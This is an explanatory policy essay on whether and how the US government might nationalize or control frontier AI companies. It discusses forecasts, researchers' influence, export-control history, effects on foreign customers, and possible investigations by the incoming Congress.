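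Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running a central AI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would determine military power, that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that no private company should be in charge of it. He thought the government might not have to seize the companies, which could more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with it and work for it much as weapons makers do.

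There is little sign of such a project yet. In 2025 the Pentagon divided its AI awards among four competitors instead of concentrating the work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" and that Anthropic lists nationalization among the risks to its investors. Both are more likely contingency planning than signs that anyone intends a takeover.

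The two forecasts differ mainly in how alarmed the government becomes. Cost and a preference for private ownership are strong obstacles as long as officials treat AI as an important industry, but they would matter much less to a president who believed AI was about to decide a war.

### Researchers as a third force

Jade Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), draws on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She treats control of a new technology as a contest among the state, companies and researchers, whose goals sometimes conflict. Her approach helps explain why the government lost the fight over encryption exports in the 1990s, when software companies and researchers both opposed it.

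Leung's argument also fits the AI cases quite well. Protesting staff at Google won in 2018 but lost in 2026, once managers had sided with the Pentagon. Anthropic's management and many of its researchers appear to share the same worries about military AI, which probably made its refusal easier to sustain. If Leung is right, officials will find it hardest to control a company whose staff and managers agree.

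### The view that state control will fail

Some writers think that if the government seized a frontier AI company, it would destroy what it was trying to control. The blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that only three or four companies can build leading models. Their lead depends on a few researchers who can leave at any time, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In jhallard's view, a copy of a model that the government took by force would fall behind the best models within about three months.

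In the essay's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude to accept military tasks that it refuses. Senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government has to rescue a company that has fallen behind its competitors. Anthropic's sales instead rose sharply after its fight with the Pentagon, but officials never forced it to retrain a model. The essay's argument that copies of a model become outdated is stronger, and it helps explain why officials wanted continuing access to new models, which Anthropic promised them in July.

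The scenario's weakness is that it assumes the company resists. If most developers cooperate, the government can get leading models without forcing anyone, and few researchers may feel strongly enough to quit.

Adam Thierer argues that Americans should resist state control of AI whether or not it would work. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he observes that every major technological revolution has brought similar calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of the current calls, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, did need state control.

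### The cost in foreign trust

The June order cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong, and nobody told them why. In a commentary, the R Street Institute argues that the order showed other countries the risk of depending on American AI and gave them a reason to build their own. The institute also warns that any later administration could use the same power against any company it disliked.

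William Reinsch once ran export controls at the Commerce Department. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites, high-performance computers and encryption among the products whose foreign buyers turned to other suppliers when American controls became too strict. After the United States tightened its satellite rules in the late 1990s, a European manufacturer sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch them. He also thinks that loose controls would let rivals such as China get dangerous technology, and that no policy avoids both problems.

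The best earlier test is PRISM, which led to predictions of huge losses for American cloud companies, but those losses never clearly appeared. AI companies could be more vulnerable because the June order stopped service, while PRISM only threatened customers' privacy. Many customers can also switch to another AI model in days or weeks, much faster than they could change cloud providers.

It is less clear what customers would switch to. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that China has its own models but Europe has no real alternative. The obvious option is models that customers can download and run themselves, because no government can switch them off remotely. The Cairo Review notes that many of the most attractive of these are Chinese. An order meant to keep an American model away from China could therefore increase the use of Chinese models elsewhere.

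No such loss is visible yet. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 47 percent in the quarter after the shutdown, down from 144 percent the quarter before. But fast growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and the totals do not separate foreign customers from American ones. Foreign governments and large companies also make such decisions slowly, so any damage may not appear in sales figures for several years.

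### What the next Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers have promised, including ones into AI companies, Nvidia, surveillance, the FCC and the White House's ties to industry. On November 23, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Speaker-designate Hakeem Jeffries promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

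Subpoenas could reveal much that is still secret about the government's dealings with AI companies. The White House can resist them by claiming executive privilege or citing classification, and the courts are slow to settle such disputes. Companies have weaker grounds for refusing. A committee that wants to see the August review scheme might therefore do better to ask the companies that officials briefed on it.

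*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and ensure that any promise matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. In the bargaining model, investigations raise q, the chance that outsiders learn of the cooperation, so companies have a stronger reason to refuse requests they could not defend in public.

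New laws will be harder to get. Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), whereas the outgoing Congress passed no law restricting AI. President Trump can veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats could attach AI provisions to defence or spending bills that he wants to sign. A law could give developers the fixed rules they have asked for, but only if Congress wrote a precise test for blocking a model. A standard as vague as the FCC's "public interest" would leave officials nearly as free to bargain as they are now.

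Members of Congress also use informal pressure, as they did when Amazon dropped WikiLeaks. In 2027, an AI company may change its plans to avoid a hearing. It could also face conflicting requests if the White House asks it to keep an arrangement confidential and a congressional committee asks for the records.
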